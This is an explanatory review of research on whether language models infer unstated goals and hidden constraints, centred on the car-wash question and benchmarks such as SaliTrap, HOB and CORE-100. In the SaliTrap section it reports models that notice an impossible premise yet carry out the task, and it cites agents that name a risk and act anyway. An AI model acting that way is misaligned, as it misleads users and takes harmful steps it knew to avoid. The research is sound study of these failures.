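# Teaching language models to infer implicit goals in everyday scenarios

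## What people leave unsaid when they act or ask

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People talk to chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, much as they talk to each other, leaving a good part of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks a neighbour for a ladder to clear the gutters doesn't add that the ladder should reach them. An implicit goal is an aim that explains a person's action or request but that the person has not stated. Researchers in this area study how well models can infer such goals and the other things people leave out, and how to train or instruct models that can't.

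### The car-wash question

Much of the recent work starts from one question. In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin (@knowmadd) told four assistants that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

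Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single gateway, then ran a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question with no other instructions and made each one choose between "drive" and "walk" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive". When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times per model, only five models got it right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models never chose "drive". Opper has a commercial interest, since the article ends by recommending its tools for supplying models with context, but Wunderlich describes the method and offers the full data for download. The five models with perfect scores include a small, cheap Gemini model but not GPT-5.2, so results on this question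 can't track general ability very closely.

The models' reasons are at least as informative as their scores. On the first run, two Perplexity models, Sonar and Sonar Pro, chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that growing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs, Sonar repeated the same discussion of food and energy but concluded "walk" every time, and neither answer took into account where the car was.

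Wunderlich had the survey company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. That is a higher rate than 46 of the 53 models achieved, but more than a quarter of the respondents still got an easy question wrong. They had two buttons and no context, and it's hard to know how many of them misread the question or hurried.

Later models do better, but not reliably. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026), the blogger chorrocks reported 51 new runs through ordinary chat interfaces, of which 21 failed. The wording was slightly different (the car is dirty, the car wash is 100 feet away). GPT-5.5 recommended walking with its thinking mode off and driving with it on, when the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Grok 4.3 failed on its default setting and passed on its two others, while Mistral Medium 3.5 failed in all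 three modes, although its predecessor had passed in two. Each of these results comes from a single run, and Wunderlich's repeated trials show that a single run can easily mislead. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models, 22 recommended walking and 12 recommended driving.

In an interview for IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says the puzzle no longer works because it has spread on Reddit and models have learned it. The May runs don't support this for the field as a whole. Her suspicion is reasonable for the models that do pass, since, as chorrocks concedes, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude reasons better here or was trained on the puzzle. No published test appears to cover models released since the summer of 2026.

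### Aims, conditions and standards

The asker states the goal, which is to wash the car, and leaves unsaid only that the car has to be at the car wash. The question therefore leaves out less than some people suggested when they blamed it. IBM quotes one commenter who called it a "stupid and unclear example". An unstated condition that must hold for a stated goal to be met is a hidden constraint. When the condition is that an object must be at the destination, it is a presence constraint. The 50 metres are a salient cue, a prominent detail that suggests an answer (walk) without regard to the goal.

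The question leaves little room for ambiguity. If the car were already at the car wash, the asker would have nothing to drive there unless they owned a second car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that walking would be right if the errand were to buy a gift card, but the asker has said what the errand is. The wording chorrocks used is slightly more ambiguous, because it says only that the car is dirty, and the listener must also guess that its owner wants it clean.

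Hidden constraints occur wherever a model gives practical advice. Li and colleagues mention a nearby pharmacy that can't fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that can't certify a document. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes someone who plans to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. In each case, a listener can infer the constraint from the stated goal and some knowledge of the world, without knowing who is asking.

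People often act without saying what they want. If a woman stands beside a pile of laundry and looks into her coin purse, most onlookers would guess that she wants coins for a washing machine. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, collected recordings of scenes like this for use with smart glasses. In one of their scripts, the wearer drops an object into a recycling bin with another type of item at hand, and the observer has to infer that she wants to search for whether that item can go in too. The observer needs evidence about the person, such as what she just did, where she is, and perhaps what she did last week, because general knowledge about recycling isn't enough to identify her goal.

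People also have standards they don't think to state. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) give the example of "Delete old documents to free up space", a request that tacitly excludes active projects and files that have no backup. An assistant that deleted the only copy of someone's thesis would achieve the stated aim but do something the person would never have agreed to, whereas walking to the car wash fails to achieve what the asker wanted. Another of their examples is a request to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor, when the thread contains internal remarks about pricing. People leave such things out because they count on shared context, and presumably also because they couldn't list everything an assistant shouldn't do.

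These cases overlap. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe a person who turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment and may still want calls from emergency contacts to come through. They treat this as an unstated goal, but it could just as easily be called a standard. The distinction is still useful because each case requires different evidence. A model can infer a hidden constraint from the goal and the facts, but it has to observe the person to infer an aim, and to infer a standard it has to know what people in general, or this person in particular, would object to. A model that handles one of these well may be poor at another, so success on the car-wash question is little evidence of how it will handle coin purses.

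### Why one action fits several goals

The woman with the coin purse may want change for the washing machine. She may instead want coins for the bus or parking, or an earring she keeps there. Perhaps she has a washing machine at home and found the purse while emptying pockets. The laundry makes change for the machine the best guess, but the other explanations remain possible.

Different plans share their early steps, so a single action is usually compatible with many of them, and the evidence that would distinguish them often comes later or lies in the surroundings. Requests can be ambiguous too. A person who asks for the nearest car wash probably has a dirty car, but might want a job there. A careful observer weighs how likely each goal was to begin with and how well the observed action would serve it. Inverse planning, which infers a goal by asking which one would make the observed actions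 sensible, expresses this reasoning as a formula. Veerabadran and colleagues allowed for this ambiguity in their grading. Their judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, receives the scripted goal as a reference, but it may also give full or half credit to a different goal that would be relevant to the scene.

An assistant could ask what the user means, but Chris Hay, another IBM scientist in the same article, thinks that this "would get annoying really quickly". Danilevsky observes that users complain both when a model keeps asking what they mean and when it jumps to conclusions. Whether a question is worth asking depends on what information is missing. The car wash example needs no question because the stated goal already settles the matter. For the coin purse, a question may be the only way to be sure, and before deleting files that have no backup, asking seems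 well worth the annoyance.

### Knowing, inferring and acting

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may have failed in one of three ways. It may lack the knowledge that a car wash cleans the cars people bring to it. It may have that knowledge but fail to infer that the user has to bring the car on this trip. Or it may make that inference and then give an answer that ignores it. The answer is "walk" in all three cases, so a score alone can't be used to identify which failure occurred.

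For the car wash, missing knowledge is the least likely explanation. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with no other instructions, and it recommended walking every time. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo admits that this follow-up is leading. It practically states the inference, so the corrections are good evidence that the model had the knowledge, but not that it could have made the inference unaided.

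There are also clear cases where a model made the inference but didn't use it in its recommendation. Jo found that in about a tenth of the failed trials, the response acknowledged that the car needed to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these responses suggested driving the car through the wash bay on arrival. Wunderlich reports a similar answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose "walk".

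Wu and colleagues measured this gap on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible as described but include numbers that could prompt a model to calculate, such as a plan for igniting a lighter 50 metres under water. A judge model sorted the responses. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, pointed it out but carried out the task anyway in 13.5%, and went ahead without raising it in 31.1%. For GLM-5.1, the corresponding figures were 27.1%, 44.0% and 28.6%. The two models failed to raise the problem about equally often, but Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded twice as often, mainly because GLM-5.1 more often pointed out the problem and then carried out the task anyway.

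*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* also reports that GLM-5.1 complies 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but this calculation leaves out the responses in which the model recognised the problem and rightly refused. With those included, the share is roughly six in ten.

The researchers then took the cases in which four of the models had pointed out the problem but complied anyway, removed the original task, and asked only about the underlying fact. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. This is expected, since the models had already mentioned the problem in their first responses, and it doesn't show how much they knew in the cases where they never raised it. The percentages are also a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had made a strong model fail.

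Models' internal states also suggest that they can register an unstated constraint without using it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two models. The classifier predicted whether the hidden constraint applied with at least 88% accuracy, even though one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, tends to miss the constraint in its answers. Similar gaps appear outside puzzles about errands. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often flag an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answer directly, and that agents (models that take actions with software tools) often name a risk and act anyway.

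### How developers train and instruct a model

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts the next piece of text. The model's knowledge of car washes comes mostly from this stage. Its tendency to associate short distances with walking plausibly does too, since people who write about car washes seldom mention that they drove there.

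Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce example answers, which is how a pretrained model usually learns to respond like an assistant. In preference tuning, they supply pairs of answers with the better one marked and train the model to favour answers like the better ones.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score leaves something out, such as whether the car reached the car wash, training doesn't reward the model for getting it right.

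Prompting does not change a model's weights. A developer or user adds instructions or facts to the text the model receives, and the effect lasts only while that text is present, so correcting a chatbot in conversation does not teach the underlying model anything. Danilevsky illustrates this with another viral puzzle, in which several assistants declared a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom unusable, when it was only upside down. Changing the model would take another round of training, and even then a single correction about the cup would compete with many millions of other pieces of data.

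## Why models overlook conditions they know about

How to stop models from recommending the walk depends on whether they lack a fact or fail to use it. More training data or a way to look things up can supply a missing fact, but a model that already has the fact needs help using it in its answer.

Most researchers who have studied the question favour the explanation that models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it, and supplying more facts does help less than one might expect. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 which car the user owned and where it was parked, correct answers rose from 0% to only 30%. Making the model write down the situation and the task before it answered raised them to 85%. The model may never have retrieved the fact, it may have retrieved it but given it too little weight, or something in the prompt may have suppressed it. The experiments provide good evidence that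 models can produce the fact under some conditions, but much weaker evidence about which of these happened.

### Changing only the distance

Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash in the car-wash question and tested seven open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of these models, so researchers can run them locally and read the exact probability of each possible next word. Five of the models belong to the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

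After each question, the researchers put the word "Final:" at the start of the model's reply and computed how probable "walk" and "drive" were as the next word. The score is the difference between the two logarithms:

*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally probable. The logarithms are natural, so a score of +2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive", and −2.2 means the reverse. The models generate no text, which removes the randomness of sampling but also prevents them from writing out any reasoning before answering.

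The distances run in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and each point averages five phrasings of the question. As a control, Li and colleagues asked the same question about a trip to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance.

If a model infers that the car must be at the car wash, the distance should not affect its answer. Its car-wash curve should be flat and stay below zero from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, while its coffee-shop curve shifts from walking to driving as the distance grows. If the model responds only to the distance, the two curves should coincide.

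Neither happened. In all seven models the car-wash curve falls with distance much as the coffee-shop curve does. The correlation between the two (*r*, which is 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step) lies between 0.80 and 0.97. But the car-wash curve is lower, on average by 2.0 to 10.1 units of log-odds, the scale on which *s* is measured. Li and colleagues report the following values:

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which "drive" wins for the car wash |
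|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

These shifts are large. For Qwen3-4B, a shift of 10.1 cuts the odds of walking by a factor of about 24,000. But the model's preference for walking 10 metres is so strong that it still favours walking to the car wash by several hundred thousand to one. The errand affects the answer only as one more consideration added to the distance, whereas a condition that has to hold should rule out any option that violates it.

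GPT-OSS-120B is the only one of the seven models that favours driving at 100 metres, the distance in Li and colleagues' standard version, and it does so in all six phrasings they tried. This is weak evidence that it understood the errand, because its curve slopes like the others (*r* = 0.92) and the errand shifts it by 2.5, less than it shifts four of the other six models. GPT-OSS-120B favours driving because it hardly favours walking in the first place. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score is +0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1, so a modest shift is enough to produce the right answer. The same shift would leave Qwen3-8B, which starts at +13.8, overwhelmingly in favour of walking. GPT-OSS-120B's success also doesn't carry over to other questions of the same kind, since it respected presence constraints in only 31.7% of its responses in the same paper's free-form benchmark.

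Li and colleagues repeated the sweep with a petrol station and a tyre shop, and the correlation was at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and errand. The tyre shop is a poor test, though, because the person in the question has a flat tyre and the answer key requires driving. The paper's own list of hidden constraints includes being unable to drive on a flat tyre.

Two further sweeps, run on six of the models, gave better results. One varied the price at a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service, and the other varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase. The paired curves were again correlated (*r* from 0.51 to 0.94), but the constraint shifted the scores far enough that five of the six models chose correctly at every price and four at every distance. The additive pattern can therefore produce reliably correct answers when the constraint has enough weight, which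 it usually doesn't for the car wash.

The researchers also replaced single phrases in the question with a blank, a vaguer phrase or a contradictory one. Replacing the distance changed the score more than replacing the goal in 20 of 21 comparisons, by a factor of 1.2 to 38. Li and colleagues treat these ratios as a rough ranking because the contradictory distance, 100 kilometres, is a more drastic change than the contradictory goal, buying a coffee.

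A model can give good advice without having a flat curve. If its curve slopes but stays below zero, it still recommends driving at every distance, and its confidence might reasonably vary a little because people do sometimes walk to a car wash to ask about prices. The six models that favour walking at 100 metres still give bad advice.

The sweep provides more limited evidence about what a model knows. A model that didn't know what a car wash requires should produce two identical curves, so the shift between them is evidence that the model knows at least something about the requirement. But the two sets of questions differ in wording besides the constraint (only one set mentions a car, for instance), and this may account for part of the shift. A question about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card would have been a closer control. Li and colleagues describe their results as behavioural,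 meaning that they relate the model's inputs to its outputs.

### Impossible errands with plausible numbers

Distance is only one kind of salient cue. SaliTrap, a benchmark of impossible requests that Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, includes about six distracting numbers in each request. One request asks how many trips a worker will need to carry 300 kilograms of sand across a site in a funnel, and what the trips will cost. It gives the funnel's diameter, the worker's stride and the price per trip, but the job is impossible because the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel.

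The 1,145 items fall into four types. In 195, a tool lacks a property that the job requires, as the funnel does. In 164, the surroundings prevent a tool from working, as when a strong magnetic field disrupts a compass. Another 301 violate the order of time or the limits of the body. In one of these, a person plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam that has already been graded. In the remaining 485, someone breaks an institution's rules, for example by paying at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens.

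The car-wash question offers a correct option for the model to choose, whereas SaliTrap requires the model to reject the request. SaliTrap therefore measures willingness to contradict the user as well as the ability to notice a problem, and its response labels are meant to separate the two. A judge model assigns Strict Pass if the response immediately identifies the impossibility and declines the task, and Refusal if it declines without showing that it understands why. Sycophantic Compliance means the response identifies the problem early but carries out the task anyway. CoT Hijacked means the model focuses on the figures and notices the problem only later ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out). Hard Fail means the response never mentions the problem.

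The name "Sycophantic Compliance" implies a motive that the judge model can't observe. The funnel request includes an instruction to ignore the funnel's weight, as a school exercise might. A model that points out the absurdity and then does the calculation may simply have taken the request for a school exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 avoided traps most often (54.8%), followed by GPT-5.5 (45.5%), Claude Opus 4.6 (44.5%) and GPT-5.4 (41.2%). The other eight models all scored below 30%, with MiniMax-M2.7 lowest at 8.8%. All 12 models failed on 207 of the items. Every model except GPT-5.5 did worse when a tool lacked a required property than when the request broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 30.3% and 63.1% respectively.

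The published rates don't quite fit the definitions. For Claude Opus 4.7, avoidance, compliance and hard failure add up to 99.4%, which leaves only 0.6% for responses in which the model noticed the problem late. But another ratio in the paper implies that such responses made up about 12%. The hard-failure rate of 31.1% therefore probably includes them, in which case the model never raised the problem in about 19% of responses.

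Keeping only items that a strong model had failed probably also distorts comparisons between the 12 models. Wu and colleagues gave each candidate item to one of four models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the model noticed the trap, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the item to hide the trap better. This lowers every model's score, but probably lowers those four models' scores most, because each item was selected for making one of them fail. The ranking of the 12 is therefore less reliable than the general finding that strong models can miss obvious impossibilities.

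As the count of numbers in a prompt increased, trap avoidance fell and late recognition rose, averaged over the 12 models. This held within each of the four types. Wu and colleagues compared different items rather than adding numbers to the same one, so their results don't establish their implied claim that each added number caused more failures. An item with many figures may well also tell a longer and more complicated story. Li and colleagues' sweep is better evidence that a cue can change an answer by itself, because only the distance changes within each errand.

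*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* also offers a mathematical model of the effect. Each item starts with log-odds of the language model noticing the trap, and every number subtracts an amount λ ≥ 0, which multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>−λ</sup>. Avoidance of the trap can then only fall or stay level as numbers accumulate. Because the mathematical model assumes that no number helps, it isn't evidence for the decline, and Wu and colleagues present it only as one way the decline could arise. It has the same form as the pattern in the distance sweep, where considerations add up on the log-odds scale and no single one overrides the rest.

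### From "can be elicited" to "was suppressed"

Asking about the underlying fact alone was one of three prompts that Wu and colleagues used when they returned to the Sycophantic Compliance cases of four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1). The prompts were:

- A warning that the task might contain an impossible premise, with an instruction to judge its feasibility first. The original task followed.
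- An announcement that the task was a deliberate trap containing one impossible premise, which the model had to identify and explain without attempting the task. The original task followed here too.
- The underlying fact alone, with a request to judge whether it was true.

After the announcement, 90.4% to 98.9% of the responses became Strict Passes, depending on the model. With the fact alone, the range was 90.1% to 96.5%. The warning worked about as well for three of the models, but it corrected only 60.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge was suppressed rather than absent.

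For some models, the test leaves out far more failures than it covers. The cases that Wu and colleagues asked about again made up 13.2% of all responses for Claude Opus 4.6, while the hard-failure rate was 41.1%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 16.1% and 59.7%. If some models don't know that a compass fails in a strong magnetic field, the evidence would be among the hard failures, which Wu and colleagues didn't ask about again.

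The prompts also give away much of the answer. From the announcement, the model learns that an impossible premise exists and that it must not do the task, which leaves little to do except find the premise. The prompt with the fact alone gives away more. According to the paper, it states the impossibility itself, in a sentence like "a slotted spoon cannot hold liquid water", so a model that agrees with whatever it reads would pass. Mixing in false statements, such as that a ladle can't hold water, would have shown whether the models were drawing on knowledge or just agreeing. The warning is the fairest of the three prompts because it doesn't indicate that anything is wrong, and it also has the weakest result for Claude Opus 4.6.

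Even if the models did produce the knowledge unaided the second time, it wouldn't follow that anything suppressed it the first time. Someone who can't remember a neighbour's name may recognise it immediately on hearing it, but that doesn't mean the name was suppressed. A test for suppression would keep the impossible task and remove only the figures. If the same model then rejected the task, the figures would be the cause. None of the three prompts makes this comparison. The warning and the announcement keep the figures and add help, while the fact alone removes the whole task along with the figures.

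An appendix to the paper acknowledges that such results do not by themselves establish a causal claim about a model's internal knowledge, but the paper's conclusion refers to suppression without this caveat. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that these models often mention a problem, carry on regardless, and can explain the problem when a prompt directs them to it. This makes prompting worth trying, and general instructions to check feasibility first raised the scores of the two models that Wu and colleagues tested them on.

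*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* describes a cleaner test, because it measures a model's knowledge separately from its choices. The researchers asked models to compare things by a numerical attribute, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and obtained each model's estimates of the numbers. The models' choices often contradicted their own estimates. Three surface cues strongly influenced the choices: how well known each thing is, which one the question mentions first, and how closely each is associated with the attribute in text. For the smaller models, a simple statistical formula using only these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own estimates did. Larger models, with 32 billion weights, relied on their numerical knowledge selectively.

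This is strong evidence that a model can know a fact and still give an answer that contradicts it. But the questions have no unstated conditions, since comparing two lengths requires no inference about what an errand involves. The result therefore makes unused knowledge a more plausible explanation for the car-wash failure, though it doesn't establish that explanation.

### Looking inside the models

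A few researchers have examined models' internal states directly, because behaviour alone can't settle what happened between the question and the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman trained a classifier to detect from these states whether a hidden constraint applied, and it was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the failure is one of "routing", meaning that the information is present but doesn't reach the decision.

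High accuracy from such a classifier, called a probe, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of examples. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by memorising which words occur, and that a model may not rely on information that a probe can find. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), for example, probes for one kind of geometric constraint scored 0.718 to 0.739 (out of 1) on eight trained models, but also 0.676 to 0.690 on networks with random weights, so most of what they found was already available in the input. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), the best probe was 83.8% accurate at predicting which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. Always guessing the most common outcome was 65.0% accurate, but a stronger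 baseline came within 6.4 points of the probe.

Li, Krishnan and Padman report no comparison with an untrained network. They kept all versions of a scenario together when splitting the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising scenarios, but it could still have learned general differences in wording. They also built their scenarios from an early benchmark. A later audit by Li and colleagues found that the benchmark's paired questions differ in length by ten words on average. If the pairs built from it share this defect, the probe may partly be detecting the wording. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe reached 87.5% by the fourth of about two dozen layers, which is at least as consistent with a difference in wording as with an inference about the errand.

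Their more informative experiment used activation patching, which changes a model's internal state and measures the effect on its answer. The researchers ran a question that spelled out the constraint and saved the model's internal state at the last word. They then ran the ordinary question, replaced the corresponding state with the saved one, and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct answer, which rose from 1.40 to 7.78 in Qwen3-14B. When they patched the same state into questions where the constraint didn't apply, the log-odds of the correct answer fell by only 0.84. If the patch had simply carried over the answer, it should have disrupted those questions about as much, so that explanation is unlikely.

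In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure changed the log-odds by −0.07, which is almost no change. Li, Krishnan and Padman call this a textbook routing failure. But they patched only one layer at one position, and the model may store or use the information elsewhere. They acknowledge that a broader intervention might work. The results from the two models differ too much to establish a common mechanism.

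In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) investigated when a model settles on its answer. In 210 runs of the car-wash question, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Neither telling it that the car was parked in the driveway nor letting it reason at length made a real difference. In one run the model began to consider what would follow "if the car is already parked near the car wash", then moved on without establishing where the car was. A first round had suggested that reasoning helped, but Jo found that a length limit had cut off many of the runs before they reached an answer. When Jo raised the limit, the apparent improvement disappeared.

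Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal states. Applied immediately before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo's tentative interpretation is that the model defaults to walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default at a late stage. This would fit the distance sweep, in which Qwen3-8B favours walking 100 metres to the car wash before it generates any text.

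The evidence is thin, as Jo says. On runs that recommended walking, the oracle identified the answer in only 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question, even when it could see the recommendation. When Jo asked it to choose between "walk" and "drive" instead, it identified the answer in 11. The unrelated prompts were about topics such as recipes and philosophy, so the oracle might have answered "walk" only because the conversation was about a short trip. A better comparison would be a question about a short trip for which the model reliably recommends driving.

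## Testing with the hidden constraint present and absent

GPT-OSS-120B's results suggest that a model can recommend driving to the car wash without giving much weight to the need to bring the car. A model that answers such a question correctly may have inferred that the car has to be there, but it may also tend to pick the more cautious option whatever the errand, or have seen the puzzle in training. A program that always printed "drive" would have scored ten out of ten on Wunderlich's test.

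A paired test adds a second, nearly identical question to which the constraint doesn't apply. Li and colleagues pair a person who wants a car washed with a person who wants a gift card from the car wash. In another pair, they replace a couch, which one person can't carry down the street, with a lamp, which most people can. A model that infers the constraint should change its answer between the two versions. A model that always recommends driving, or always recommends walking because the distance is short, gets exactly one of the two questions right.

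### Scoring a pair

In both pairs, driving is the action that the constraint demands when it applies. Li and colleagues call this the constraint-heavy action and measure how often a model chooses it in each version:

- *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the model chooses it when the constraint applies (A for "active").
- *p*<sub>R</sub> is the probability that the model chooses it when the constraint doesn't apply (R for "removed").

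Selectivity is the difference between them:

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

A model that always answers both versions correctly has a selectivity of 1. If the constraint makes no difference to its answers, its selectivity is 0, however often it recommends driving. A negative value means the model recommends driving more often when the constraint is absent than when it is present.

Under-activation, or missing a constraint that applies, has the rate 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>. Over-activation, or acting on a constraint that doesn't apply, has the rate *p*<sub>R</sub>. Balanced accuracy *B* is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. With the constraint present its accuracy is *p*<sub>A</sub>, and with the constraint absent it is 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>, because the other action is now correct. So

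*B* = (*p*<sub>A</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

Most tests of hidden constraints report only *p*<sub>A</sub>. Subtracting *B* from it gives the amount by which such a test flatters a model:

*p*<sub>A</sub> − *B* = (*p*<sub>A</sub> − 1 + *p*<sub>R</sub>) / 2 = (*p*<sub>R</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)) / 2

A test made up only of trap questions overstates balanced accuracy by half the amount by which over-activation exceeds under-activation. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-heavy action every time the constraint applied (*p*<sub>A</sub> = 1.00) and 18% of the time when it didn't (*p*<sub>R</sub> = 0.18), so its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 0.91. A trap-only test would give it a perfect score, which is 0.09 too high, or half of 0.18. For the program that always prints "drive", the same test would be 0.50 too high.

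A model with a gap of zero makes the two errors equally often, but it may still make many of both. In an experiment from May 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman found that Qwen3-14B was right 76.2% of the time with the constraint and 76.5% without it. They correctly classify the model as balanced, but it was wrong on nearly a quarter of each kind of question.

Balanced accuracy also weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash and leaves the dirty car at home wastes the whole trip. Anyone choosing an assistant would do better to look at *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> separately.

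### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

Li and colleagues first tried pairs on a large scale in the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts: 142 questions with a hidden constraint, 141 rewrites without one, 187 variants that change how strong the cue is or how openly the constraint is stated, and 30 controls. The cue is that an option is closer, faster or cheaper, or has a name that sounds right, as "gas station" does for someone with a damaged tyre. The five families of constraint are presence, capability (a person can't carry a sofa on foot), validity (the car has a flat tyre), scope (the business doesn't offer the service) and procedure (the shop has already closed).

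Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words, and Qwen3-32B graded the answers. On questions with a constraint, the models averaged 61.5% for presence, 81.7% for procedure, 83.9% for scope, 91.0% for capability and 93.3% for validity. Presence was the weakest family for 12 of the 14 models, with scores ranging from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Average accuracy over all families was 84.2% with the constraint and 73.9% without it. Removing the constraint lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80.8% to 51.9%, which suggests that many of its correct answers came from a default response. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 87.2%, a pattern that an earlier version of *The Model Says Walk* describes as consistent with genuine reasoning. But a bias toward the easier option would produce the same pattern, and would also fit the model's poor results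 on presence constraints.

HOB can't support much more than this, because its pairs differ in too many ways. The car-wash question mentions a road trip the next day. Its rewrite drops the trip and adds a friend's birthday along with the gift card. When Li and colleagues later checked 100 of the pairs, only four differed by at most two words and also had a character similarity of at least 80%. If a model's answer changes between the two questions in a pair, the constraint is only one of several possible reasons.

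In the car-wash family, the versions with a strong, medium or weak cue leave out the errand, which is washing the car. One reads "The car wash is literally 50 meters from my front door" and asks whether to walk or drive, and only "drive" is correct. The weak version puts the car wash two miles away, a distance many people would drive for any purpose. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with strong cues to 84.3% with weak ones over 19 matched scenarios, but if other families have the same defect, part of that rise is unrelated to hidden constraints.

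The answer key is doubtful in places. While reworking the scenarios, the researchers dropped two on which a well-informed model would have lost marks. One assumed that household bleach can't chlorinate a pool, though it can, and the other assumed that jewellers don't replace watch batteries, though many do.

The grading is also least reliable on questions without a constraint, where reliability matters most for a paired test. Two people regraded 300 answers without seeing Qwen3-32B's verdicts. They agreed with those verdicts on 87% and 75% of the answers to questions without a constraint, compared with 89% to 97% on the other kinds of question. Qwen3-32B was also one of the 14 models tested.

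The best-known result from HOB is that no model scored above 75%. This is a strict score, which counts a prompt as correct only if all ten answers are correct. It covers all 500 prompts, including the controls and the questions without a constraint, and the revised paper warns that it doesn't measure how well models override a cue. Li and colleagues now use HOB only for its breadth.

### CORE-100

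Their replacement, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each in four versions. Two form the pair, one with the hidden constraint and one without it. A third states the constraint openly by adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". The fourth adds an irrelevant clause of similar length in the same place, to check that any improvement comes from the meaning of the clause and not from the extra words.

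Li and colleagues allowed a single edit between the paired questions, which could differ in length by at most two words and differed by a quarter of a word on average. Five people rated each version, and no one saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. At least four of the five had to prefer the constraint-heavy action when the constraint was present, and at least four had to prefer the alternative when it was absent. Two auditors then compared the questions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

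Of 141 candidates, 41 were excluded, including the car-wash and gift-card scenario, which failed validation even after a rewrite. The paper gives no more specific reason, but 71.5% of people in the Rapidata poll chose to drive to the car wash, which would have fallen short of a four-in-five threshold.

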